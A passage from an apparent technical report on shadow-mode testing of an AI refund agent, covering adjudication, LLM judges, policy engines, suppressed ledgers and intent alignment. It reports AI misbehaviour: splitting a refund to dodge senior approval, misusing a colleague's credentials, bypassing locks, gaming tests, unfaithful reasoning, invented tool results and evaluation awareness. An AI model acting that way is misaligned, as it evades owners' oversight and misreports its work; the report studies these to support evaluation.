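| Candidate error | The agent refunds a "missing" parcel although the courier's photo shows it at the right door | Count it against the agent and look for similar cases |
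| Incumbent error | A clerk opens the wrong order and declines an honest request | Count it in the agent's favour and correct the refund |
| Faulty model of the environment | A stub response reports a closed account, so the agent declines | Repair the test and run the case again |
| Unclear evidence | A customer says the box was empty, and nobody can check | Leave the case open and report it separately |

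Sometimes the shadow decision and the live decision differ but are both acceptable. For example, one clerk might replace a scratched kettle and another might refund it. A reviewer required to choose only one as correct would mark an acceptable decision as an error.

The engineers who built the agent will find it easy to blame a bad decision on a bad stub, so they may put the agent's mistakes in the last two rows of the table. Someone else should sort the disagreements, and the shop should publish the size of each group. If 150 of the 600 disagreements remain unclear, the agent's score is a range. The low end counts all 150 as agent errors, and the high end counts them all as correct decisions.

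*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that act on someone's behalf. If an essential fact is disputed or unknown, nobody may mark the case as fulfilled. Testers also record the outcome, the quality of the evidence and the amount of human work the agent caused separately, rather than averaging them into one score. The rules are sensible, but so far the researchers have illustrated them with invented cases and haven't tested them on a working business.

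Some systems skip adjudication and treat the human decision as correct. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a deployed agent that gives reference answers while human auditors continue to review every case. Each mismatch counts as an error by the agent, and when five or more errors have the same root cause, the system starts a new round of rule changes. Grouping errors by cause is a good way to find faults, but if the auditors make the same mistake five times, the system will learn it. Although the paper calls the system an agent, its decisions come from about 600 lines of ordinary rules, with the language model fallback switched off.

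*Trace2Policy* also suggests that, as accuracy improves, cases where the agent and auditors agree could gradually skip human review. In the refund shop, that would end human review of the group that contained 152 of the 252 known frauds. Continuing to review a small random sample of agreed cases would avoid this with little extra work.

### Language models as judges

Many teams use a language model in place of human reviewers because it could read all 10,000 cases overnight. Such judges have known biases and may favour the answer they read first, the longer answer, or text that resembles their own. All three biases matter when comparing an agent with a clerk. The agent writes more, and if the same company's model powers both agent and judge, the agent's reasoning will resemble the judge's own writing.

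The shop can easily reduce some of this bias. It can run each comparison twice with the order reversed and discard verdicts that change, show the judge only the decisions and evidence without the explanations, and use a judge from a different developer. None of these steps helps if the judge lacks the necessary information. For example, a judge given only the database record has no more information about the phone call than the agent had.

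The judge therefore needs its own test against people. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI systems for global health, fixed in advance how large a difference from human scores would matter. It treated an odds ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as practically equal, where 1 means that the judge gives high scores as readily as people do. For average scores, it allowed a difference of 0.20 points. A judge counted as equivalent only if a statistical model gave a probability of at least 95% that the difference was within these limits. Otherwise it was classed as lenient, harsh or, if there was too little evidence, inconclusive. Without the last category, a small test that failed to find a difference would be taken as proof that there was none. A shop could copy this method with a few hundred adjudicated refunds.

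In a shadow run, the shop should compare averages and also count how many known errors the judge catches and how many good decisions it flags. A judge that passes ten bad refunds and fails ten good ones has the same average as a perfect judge.

These rates matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a judge with the *Gecko* judge's rates for real tools (87.5% for failures, 96.7% for successes) checked the shop's 9,400 agreements, and 200 of them were wrong. It would catch 175 of these and also flag about 304 correct ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be false. The judge would still be useful, because people would have 479 cases to check instead of 9,400. But if the shop reported all 479 as errors, its count would be more than twice the true number. The judge would also pass the other 25 errors, so people should check a random sample of the cases it passed.

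### What operators have reported

The most useful evidence would be a report from a company that ran an AI agent in shadow mode, gave the number of events and the agreement rate, and then published what happened once the agent could act. Such before-and-after figures seem scarce, and the available reports from 2026 each cover only part of that sequence.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run in a live system for language model agents. The candidate was an observer, a program that checks the agents' output for signs of fabricated content. On the first day, its rule for detecting repeated boilerplate raised a false alarm because about ten content sources shared a star-rating field that legitimately repeats. In enforcing mode, the alarm would have recurred daily and obscured real warnings. The developers changed the rule the same day to flag only repeated descriptive sentences.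 When they reran their offline tests, the observer still passed all six defence checks and raised no false alarms in four harmless cases.

The official test period then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July, and the observer raised no alarms. The developers had fixed their rules for excluding days before they read the data, so they couldn't drop an inconvenient day afterwards. The result is good evidence that the repaired observer rarely raises false alarms, but not that it catches fabrications in live use, because there may have been none to catch or it may have missed them all. Adding a few known fakes to the observer's copy of the data during the run would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

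The auditors in *Trace2Policy* could supply agreement figures from live use, but only if they decide before they see the agent's answer.

Qin and colleagues' simulated robot experiment comes closest to covering the full sequence. It recorded what happened after activation, as well as faults that shadow deployment found and a sandbox had missed. Robots that installed every upgrade immediately completed 72.9% of their tasks, against 67.4% for those that tested upgrades first. But by the last of six rounds, 60% of the untested activations were unsafe, compared with none of the tested ones. Some tested upgrades still drifted after activation, and in these scenarios the system successfully returned to the old version 79.8% of the time.

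*MetaRoute-Bench* proposes a sequence of tests to obtain the missing figures. A team first replays old cases, then uses shadow mode to estimate disagreement and cost, and then lets the candidate act on low-risk tasks with a person ready to take over. Finally, the team assigns work to the old and new systems at random, or switches departments over in a random order, and measures how many tasks each system completes successfully. The shadow run only has to find the cases where the two systems differ, because the randomised comparison supplies the outcomes needed to judge whether the candidate is better.

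## Checking proposed actions against policy

The shop may never learn whether the 200 customers whom only the agent would have refunded were honest. But it can tell immediately whether those refunds would have broken its $300 cap, because that depends only on the refund's size and the customer's history. This is why compliance is often easier to judge than correctness. The shop can check all 10,000 proposals without waiting for outcomes, and it can check the clerks' decisions the same way to see how often people break the rules.

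*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats a rule as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what the organisation's agents have done. The action's result isn't an input, because the check has to run before the action. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but sorting the shop's rules by which of these inputs they need shows which rules a shadow run can check.

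| Rule | What the check needs | Where a shadow run can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds over $200 need senior approval | The amount and any approval | The logged proposal |
| Look up the delivery record before refunding a missing parcel | The agent's earlier steps | The log for that request |
| No more than $300 per customer in 30 days | The customer's other refunds | A running total, which suppression can make wrong |
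| Email the customer within a day of paying | The agent's later steps | The log, if the agent continues after the stopped payment |
| Refund scratches only if they are "serious" | A judgement about the photo | A reviewer or another model |

### From proposal to verdict

Agents can express the same action in several ways. One call might refund "USD 250.00" and another might credit 25,000 cents, and a rule that looks only for refunds over $200 would miss the credit. The shop's software should put each proposal into a standard form before checking it against policy. Fatmi's form includes the actor, the system affected, the operation, the object, the parameters, the possible extent of the effects and the context. It leaves out the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't change the verdict.

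The standard form also needs a request number. Fatmi's software treats proposals with identical forms as one action, and when he sent it a million copies of one request, it never carried out the action twice. This prevents accidental double payments, but without request numbers the software could treat a customer's separate $90 claims for two lamps as one claim.

Next, the software attaches the state, which it should read from the original records, not the agent's summary. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance, where three or more material exceptions to the guidelines require a senior decision. An application starts with four exceptions. One program resolves an address mismatch, another removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third decides that a discrepancy in floor area is too small to matter. Each program stays within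 its permissions, but the final check counts only one exception and doesn't escalate the case.

The policy engine, the program that applies the rules, then permits each proposed action, refuses it or escalates it to a person. AWS's *policy integration*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, contains a rule that permits an agent to pay refunds under $500. The rule checks only the current request, so a hundred refunds of $499 would all pass. Engines differ in how they combine rules. AWS refuses any action that no rule permits, and a single matching prohibition overrides every permission. A shop using this system should write its cap as a prohibition, so that a forgotten permission for larger refunds can't override it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, approves an action if any one of the agent's policies allows it, even if stricter ones don't.

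For the $140 coffee grinder, the record might look like this:

```
time         10:02
actor        refund agent, version 3
action       refund
object       request 7731, order 58213
amount       $140
state        refunds in past 30 days: $180
rules        version 12
verdict      refuse
decided by   30-day cap: $180 + $140 = $320, limit $300
```

The shop can group violations by the rule that flagged them, and it can rerun the saved proposals to see how many a $250 cap would have blocked. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for controlling groups of agents, also records which stage produced each decision. It applies exact rules first and assesses an action's meaning only when those rules don't settle the matter. Recording the stage is useful because verdicts based on judgement are less reliable, especially if the agent and the judge run on similar language models.

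### Stopping the agent or only logging refusals

A shadow run does not carry out the agent's actions. A separate setting determines whether the policy engine enforces its refusals or only records them (report-only enforcement).

| | Engine only logs refusals | Engine enforces refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions stopped | No money leaves, and the agent continues as if the $140 refund had succeeded | No money leaves, and the agent learns of the refusal and may propose $120 |
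| Agent's actions carried out | The customer receives $140, and the log shows a violation | The engine blocks the $140 refund, as in normal live use |

AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* defines a log-only mode that records whether the policy engine would have allowed each call but doesn't enforce the decision. Fatmi calls a similar setting "shadow mode". A shop that relied on either setting to hold back actions, with no other barrier in place, would pay real refunds, including those that broke its rules.

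In a shadow run, logging alone shows how often the agent breaks the rules when nothing corrects it. Enforcing refusals shows how it responds to them, which matters if the shop plans to keep the engine once the agent is live. The shop can begin with logging and then switch to enforcement, but it should report the two periods separately.

### How PayPal introduces new rules

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes report-only enforcement at PayPal. The company's gateway carries requests to language models for more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses. Its budget rules limit each person's daily, weekly or monthly spending on models. The gateway always counts spending, and a separate switch controls whether it blocks anyone. Pilot groups have their own switch, which can be set to off, shadow or authoritative.

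A new budget counts everything a person has spent in the current period, including spending from before the rule was added. Suppose an administrator adds a monthly cap of $500 on the 20th, when one developer has already spent $620. If enforcement is on, the gateway can block her next request. In shadow mode, it shows her usage as 124% of the limit and lets her continue. The administrator can then see how many people the cap would block, and either warn them or change the cap. The administrator can also test a draft rule on current spending before enabling it.

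The trial also limits the damage from a faulty rule. If the gateway can't evaluate a spending rule, it refuses the request when enforcement is on but only logs the error in shadow mode. Without a trial, one broken rule could cut off AI tools across the company. Sasidharan and colleagues present the practice as a lesson from running the system, not as the result of an experiment.

A count of logged refusals can exaggerate a rule's effect. If the developer makes 300 more requests that month, the log will contain 300 refusals, although under enforcement she would probably have stopped or asked for a higher limit after the first few. Administrators should therefore also count how many people were refused. PayPal also shows users their usage during the trial, so some may cut back before the rule can block them.

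On 3 March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a policy engine for agents' tool calls. According to AWS, the engine can evaluate log-only rules alongside enforced ones on the same request. It enforces new rules by default, so a rule takes effect without a trial if the administrator forgets to choose log-only mode.

Operating-system security follows a similar sequence. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026) describes access-control software that administrators first run in a learning mode, which adds permissions for whatever programs do. They review the resulting rules, run the software in a permissive mode to find missing permissions, and then switch to enforcement. A shop that generated rules from its agent's behaviour would need to review them carefully, because they could permit the agent's mistakes.

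Even a rule that blocks nothing can cause an outage, because the computer still has to evaluate it. In July 2019 Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, deployed new firewall rules in a simulated mode that logged problems without blocking visitors. One rule contained a search pattern that used up the processing power Cloudflare's servers needed for web traffic, and visitors to many sites received error pages (Cloudflare, 2019). Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) lists the use of the same machines for simulated and enforced rules among the contributing factors. The shop could avoid this by checking logged proposals on a separate machine.

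### Violations that suppression hides

At PayPal, people's requests go through during the trial, so the spending totals are real. In the refund shop, the agent's payments never happen, so a rule that depends on a spending total can give the wrong result.

Suppose a customer with no recent refunds asks for a $90 refund four times in one month, each time for a different item. The agent proposes paying each request, but the staff decline them all. The live ledger therefore shows $0 in refunds whenever the policy engine checks the cap, so all four proposals pass. If the shop had carried them out, the customer would have received $360.

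| Request | New total using the live ledger | Verdict | New total using proposed refunds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $90 | $90 | Permit | $90 | Permit |
| Second $90 | $90 | Permit | $180 | Permit |
| Third $90 | $90 | Permit | $270 | Permit |
| Fourth $90 | $90 | Permit | $360 | Refuse |

Kurady and colleagues describe a related failure in live systems. An agent makes three purchases of $90, each within a $100 limit, but exceeds its daily limit of $250 because nothing tracks the running total of $270. The refund shop's check does use a running total and would work in live operation, but the total stays at zero in the shadow run.

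To fix this, the policy engine should check the cap against a ledger of proposed actions, like the one for the kettle and toaster customer. The ledger should start with the real refunds from the 30 days before the run, then add the refund the agent proposed for each request instead of the one the clerk paid. If the agent failed to answer a request, the ledger can use the clerk's payment.

The engine also has to check and update the ledger in one step. If a customer's total is $210 and two copies of the agent each propose $90 at the same moment, both proposals could be checked against $210 and pass, although together they would bring the total to $390. *AESP* prevents this by reserving the amount during the check, before it processes another request.

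Rules about combinations of actions need the same treatment. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes checking each new action against a record of the agent's earlier actions. For example, a shop might let an agent export customer addresses or email outside suppliers, but not both in one session. In a shadow run, the record must include stopped actions, or the engine will find no conflict when the agent proposes the export and then the email. The method's guarantee also requires a complete list of forbidden combinations, checks that run one at a time, and rules that don't change during the session.

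The ledger counts every proposed payment as successful. If the provider would have rejected the second $90 because of a technical fault, the real total would have been $270 and the fourth refund would have complied. With a 2% rejection rate and independent failures, all four payments would succeed about 92% of the time. But failures may not be independent, since a closed bank account could cause all four to fail. The shop can report how many payments would have to fail for a violation to disappear. One failure would be enough here, but a customer with ten proposed refunds of $90 would be over the cap unless at least seven failed.

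A violation in the ledger also isn't necessarily the agent's mistake, because the agent read a live total of $0 when it made its fourth proposal. Rerunning the request with a history of $270, as in the toaster case, would show whether the agent ignored the cap or the shadow run caused the apparent violation.

The ledger can also miss violations. Kurady and colleagues point out that a running total is wrong if one person's records are split between several identities. A customer with two email addresses could receive $180 under each, $360 in all, without exceeding the cap on either account. The total is also wrong if records are missing, and later analysis cannot recover a proposal that the shop failed to log.

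### Decisions that go out of date

Even with a correct total, a refund that complies when the agent proposes it may no longer comply when the payment goes out. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that can approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment is made. If the payment system relies on the earlier approval, it pays a claim that now needs senior review.

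The system saves the facts and rules each approval depended on and cancels the permission to pay if any of them changes. Just before payment, it checks that the permission is still current. Even if the estimate returns to $4,800, the old permission stays cancelled and the claim needs a new decision.

Bhadane and colleagues tested this by replaying 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after the agent had received them. Their system identified all 15, holding 14 actions before they started and compensating for one that had already begun when the facts changed. A simpler system that checked only once carried out all 15. Their system required more human work, sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the simpler system. The researchers wrote the rules and the cases, and they chose a comparison system that couldn't check again, so the results show that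 the design works as specified but not how often approvals become invalid in a real business.

Checking again after every change would be wasteful. In five further scripted cases full of irrelevant events, a version that treated any change as important made 74 new decisions, while the one that tracked only relevant facts made none. But the narrower method works only if the list of relevant facts is complete. Muro's *After 'Allow'* describes a $42,000 supplier payment that passes every check, followed three minutes later by a fraud review of the supplier while the payment is still queued. The fraud review matters, though a change in the supplier's headquarters may not. Muro also recommends deciding in advance what to do if the fraud-checking service is unavailable when the payment is due.

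An ordinary shadow run doesn't test the gap between approval and execution because it stops the action as soon as the agent proposes it. The proposal never waits in a payment queue, where something could change before execution.

Delayed re-checking covers part of the gap. Suppose the shop sends refunds at 6 p.m. and forbids refunds for missing parcels that have since arrived. At 11 a.m. the agent proposes a $90 refund for a parcel that the courier then delivers at 4 p.m. The shop can hold the logged proposal until 6 p.m. and run the rules again with the latest delivery record, which shows that the refund no longer complies. The shop should use the same delay it expects in live operation. It also has to ignore changes the clerk made while handling the same request. Otherwise, a rule against paying settled requests would make nearly every proposal seem out of date.

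The delayed check can show how often proposals expire, but not whether the live payment system would hold them. Facts can also change after the final check but before the bank completes the payment. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the system may send a valid payment twice. The shop has to test these cases with real or test payments.

### What a clean record leaves open

A run with no violations, even after the ledger and the delayed checks, shows only that the agent's proposals complied with the rules the shop gave the policy engine. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that its engine excludes actions that violate the policy, but it doesn't claim that the policy is complete. If the shop never wrote a rule that refunds must go to the original card, the agent could propose sending one to a stranger's account, and the proposal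 would pass every check. Reviewers who read a sample of permitted proposals may notice the missing rule.

Some rules may also have been tested only a few times. If only 3 of the 10,000 requests were for more than $200, the clean record for senior approval depends on at most three cases. The shop should report how many proposals tested each rule and how many came close to its limit. It can then use recorded or invented cases to test the rules that rarely came up.

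An agent can also follow every rule as written but still defeat the purpose of one, for example by splitting a $260 refund into two $130 payments so that neither needs senior approval.

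## Checking whether decisions match what the owner intended

Suppose a customer's $260 espresso machine arrived with a cracked boiler. She is honest and has had no other refunds this month, and the agent proposes refunding her in two payments of $130. The proposal is correct because she deserves the money. It also complies with the rules, because each payment is below the $200 threshold for senior approval and the total is below the $300 cap. But the owner wrote the approval rule so that an experienced person would review every large refund before it was paid, and splitting this one avoids that review.

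Intent alignment is the agreement of a decision with what the owner wanted, beyond what the written rules say.

| | Question | What settles it | The split refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Did the customer deserve the money? | The facts of the case | Passes |
| Compliance | Did the payments break a written rule? | The policy engine | Passes |
| Intent alignment | Would the owner have wanted it done this way? | The owner's judgement | Fails |

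The owner could add a rule that counts all payments for one order together, and the policy engine would catch the next split refund. But intent alignment covers whatever the owner hasn't yet thought to write down, so a fixed program can never check all of it.

Writing the rule down may not be enough either. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested coding agents for "overeagerness", meaning actions beyond what a reasonable user would expect. In one scenario, the agent's own password fails and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. Agents misused the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. In another scenario, a file that the agent needs to edit is locked. When the researchers added a written instruction not to bypass such locks, two of the three models stopped bypassing them, but Kimi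 K3 sometimes still did.

Agents can also pass a check without achieving its purpose. *Building to the Test* (2026) examines coding agents that delivered a software library along with a demonstration page. In one case, the researchers disabled the library's code for setting column widths and reran the tests. The same 29 tests passed because the agent had put a second copy of the code in the demonstration, so passing them did not show that the library's own code worked.

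### What the log shows about intent

A shadow run has an advantage over a sandbox for checking intent, because the requests are real and the team can ask the owner what they wanted. Much of what an owner wants exists only as habits and informal permissions, and *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that uses simulated users and services, acknowledges that a sandbox can't reproduce all of these. Its simulated user also has a fixed intent, whereas real people give incomplete instructions and change their minds.

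The log for the espresso machine might contain four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Two refunds of $130 for one order, eight seconds apart | The customer may have paid with two cards |
| Earlier steps | The agent tried a $260 refund, learned that it needed approval, then tried $130 twice | The agent may have misread the refusal as a technical limit |
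| Stated reasons | "Splitting the payment to speed up the refund" | The real cause may be different |
| Owner's judgement | "I would have wanted Maria to see this first" | The owner may answer differently next month |

The earlier steps are often more useful than the action. Two payments alone might look odd yet be innocent, but the failed attempt at $260 makes an innocent explanation much less likely. The shop would lose this evidence if it logged only final proposals.

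Only the owner, or someone who can speak for her, can give the last kind of evidence. An experienced clerk can decide whether a photo is forged, but he may not know why the owner chose $200. The owner should first see the request and say what she would have wanted, then see the agent's proposal, and finally its reasons. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* warns that an agent's framing of a request can influence people, and a fluent explanation could lead an owner to accept something she would otherwise have rejected. Showing her a few cases twice, some weeks apart, would reveal how consistent her judgements are.

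The owner can't review 10,000 requests, so the shop has to choose which ones to show her. Good candidates are refunds just under a limit, repeated payments for one order and proposals that followed a refusal, along with a random sample, as in adjudication.

### Why the stated reasons can mislead

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that people increasingly use agents' written reasoning as an audit log, which is unsound if the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. An owner with 200 cases to review will be tempted to do the same and read only the explanations.

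A good deal of evidence shows that a model's written reasoning sometimes leaves out what influenced its decision. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews this work, including a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues on whether reasoning models admit to relying on hints. The models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. If the refund agent behaved like this, it could respond to the $200 limit and write only about the customer's convenience.

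An agent's reasoning can also be genuine without supporting its decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. It also found that the measured gap between stated and actual decisions varied tenfold depending on whether the stated decision came from the last matching phrase in the text or from a tag the agent was required to use. A shop that wants to compare stated and actual decisions should therefore give the agent a separate field for its decision.

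Researchers can change a model's reasoning to test whether its answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a serious mistake in one step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

The shop can run a simpler version on the request itself by rerunning the espresso machine case ten times with the original $200 limit and ten times with a $300 limit, changing nothing else. If the agent splits the refund eight times in the first group and never in the second, the approval limit is almost certainly the cause, even if the agent gave a different reason. The shop can do this without paying any refunds, because the suppression layer blocks them in all 20 runs.

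A harmless explanation doesn't prove that a decision was harmless, but an agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping. They can point to a cause that the shop wouldn't have thought to test, and if the agent writes that it is avoiding approval, the shop has less to investigate.

### Checking each action against the request

Errico's AARM specification is meant to build a check on intent into the barrier. A conforming system must check each action against both fixed policy and the user's request. It must also keep a record of that request, where available, along with the agent's earlier actions and the kinds of data the agent has read.

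This gives the system more choices than a permission list would. For example, a user might ask for a sales summary for the company's leaders, and the agent might read customer records and then email an outside partner. Both actions may be permitted, but together they don't fit the request, so the system refuses the email. If a user asks the agent to clear out test data, the system may allow a deletion it would normally refuse, or ask a person to confirm it. When the evidence is unclear, the system holds the action until it has more.

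Errico also recommends, but doesn't require, a numerical measure of how far an action has drifted from the request:

```
distance = 1 - cosine( embed(original request), embed(current action) )
```

To "embed" a text is to use a model to turn it into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A refund agent that started changing a customer's delivery address would probably score a larger distance than one that issued her refund.

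The measure would almost certainly miss the split refund, because two payments of $130 for an espresso machine are about as close in meaning to "please refund my espresso machine" as one payment of $260. A more basic problem is that the request comes from the customer, who would be happy with a quick, unreviewed payment, while the rule comes from the owner. A shop using AARM would have to give the system a statement of the owner's purposes and check actions against that too.

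AARM has to decide before each action takes effect, often within a fraction of a second, while a shadow run can wait a week for the owner to answer. Errico sets no universal threshold for the distance and advises calibrating it for each deployment. The owner's verdicts from a shadow run could help with this by supplying examples of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Errico presents no experiment on the intent check and lists inferring intent as an open problem, since some harmful actions may look exactly like legitimate ones.

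### OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations

A developer that releases a model to millions of people can't ask an owner about each reply. OpenAI's deployment simulation instead replays recent, rather than live, production conversations to forecast how often a new model will show each unwanted behaviour on a list. Both this simulation and a shadow run address whether behaviour before release predicts behaviour afterwards.

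Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). As in the Codex test, the new model wrote the next reply in a random sample of the old model's conversations. A grading model then checked each reply for misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as their forecast. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way.

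They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were mostly disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. Several of the other nine relate directly to what the owner intended, such as inventing facts, misstating what a tool returned and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done.

In 13 cases, the real rate of a category rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation forecast the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for estimates based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of conversations that had previously led models to misbehave.

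The simulation's advantage is real but smaller than it appears from the 12 against 7 result. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where the prompts indicated no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The comparison pools three changes of model and covers only disallowed content, because the difficult prompts exist only for those categories.

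Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The researchers had registered their scoring method in advance, and one of their comparisons was with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The score for each category was:

```
score = -[ K × log(p) + (N - K) × log(1 - p) ] / N
```

N is the number of real replies, K is the number that showed the misbehaviour, and p is the predicted rate. Lower scores are better, and the score rises sharply if a forecast says a misbehaviour will almost never happen and it then does. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study didn't support the claim that the simulation forecasts rates better than that assumption.

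Four categories show how this happened. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Closer to the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

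The simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. It also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they rose. Leaving out that one category would have given the simulation a better average than the no-change forecast. Because the average depends so heavily on one category, a developer deciding whether to release a model would learn more from the individual rows.

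The researchers preregistered their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and preregistered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real results.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, for example, can give a correct answer and still defeat the owner's purpose. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaves as though it had searched for information, so the user believes it consulted a source. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that release.

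For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The researchers considered two possible causes of such errors. The test environment might differ from the real one, for example because a tool works differently, or the traffic might have changed because people had different conversations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2. To tell these apart, they also had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations after its release.

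```
A   GPT-5.4 redoing replies in GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
B   GPT-5.4 redoing replies in its own conversations
C   GPT-5.4 in real use

error from changed traffic      A compared with B
error from the environment      B compared with C
total error                     A compared with C
```

A and B differ only in their conversations. B and C have the same model and kind of traffic, so the difference between them must come mainly from the environment. If A is 5, B is 10 and C is 40, changed traffic accounts for a factor of 2 and the environment for a factor of 4, so the forecast is off by a factor of 8. The two errors can also cancel out. If C were 5, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is good.

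The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the test replies through different software from that used in production. They say they have since fixed this, but the study doesn't show how much the fix helped.

A shadow run in the refund shop removes some of the error caused by changed traffic, because the agent receives today's requests. It doesn't remove the error caused by the environment, because every stub response differs from live use. If the shop has to choose, OpenAI's results suggest it would gain more from making the agent's environment accurate than from collecting a slightly more representative set of requests.

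The results may also be too optimistic for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work as for the others. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, because old chat logs contain few long tasks with tools, but an owner can't assume that a method validated on chat will work on a refund agent.

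Sheahan and Carroll also tested how much accuracy the grader loses without access to the model's private reasoning. The average error across categories of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on what the model believed. A company that uses a model without access to its reasoning can therefore still measure many kinds of misbehaviour, but it will be much worse at detecting concealed uncertainty.

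### Evaluation awareness

A forecast also fails if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Williams and colleagues measured this by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify each conversation as ordinary use or an evaluation.

| Material | Share labelled as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
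| Simulated deployment | 5.12% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The detector recognised conventional tests mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Its false alarms on real conversations often involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulated conversations started from real ones, so they contained few such signs.

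The researchers also measured how often the model said in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, explain why both kinds of measurement are useful. A model can notice a test without saying so, so the rate of voiced suspicion is a lower bound on awareness. The rate from a detector asked to look for tests is probably closer to an upper bound.

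These reassuring figures come from chat, where the model's task ends when it writes a reply. The refund agent acts and then looks at the results. An unchanged refund total, the read-after-write problem, would be evidence that its payment had no effect. Other signs may include refund numbers that don't follow the usual pattern or a payment service that always responds in exactly two milliseconds. The ChatGPT conversations gave Williams and colleagues' detector no evidence of this kind.

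Other 2026 research shows that agents notice such details. *Trilemma* (2026) has a separate label for reasoning about how an artificial environment runs, and one example is an agent's remark that time advances very slowly between tool calls. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents running a simulated space habitat inferred that it was a simulation from placeholder names, among other things. Two readings from one watch also had the same timestamp, which wouldn't happen in real life. After the researchers corrected these faults, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only 3 reports from 672 episodes, and none of them claimed that the agent was in a simulation. But the paper notes that the corrections changed what agents wrote and can't guarantee what they believed was real.

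Lim and Neo's experiment comes closest to a shadow run. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model write the user's later messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. Three agents each continued every session in three scenarios, making 900 tests. The agent voiced some suspicion that it was being tested in five of them, but never said so outright. Agents voiced suspicion in 1 in 100 untouched real sessions.

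Three of the five suspicions came from the locked-file scenario, in which the agent's write fails. In one, Kimi K3 wondered whether the lock was a "test/sandbox mechanism". A blocked write can prompt suspicion, but it rarely did. The experiment lasted at most three exchanges, though, and the agent received an error, which is normal in programming. A shadow run continues all day, and the agent usually receives success messages that later evidence may contradict. No published test seems to have measured how often an agent notices that its writes to live records are being suppressed.

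### A model that behaves well only when its actions don't count

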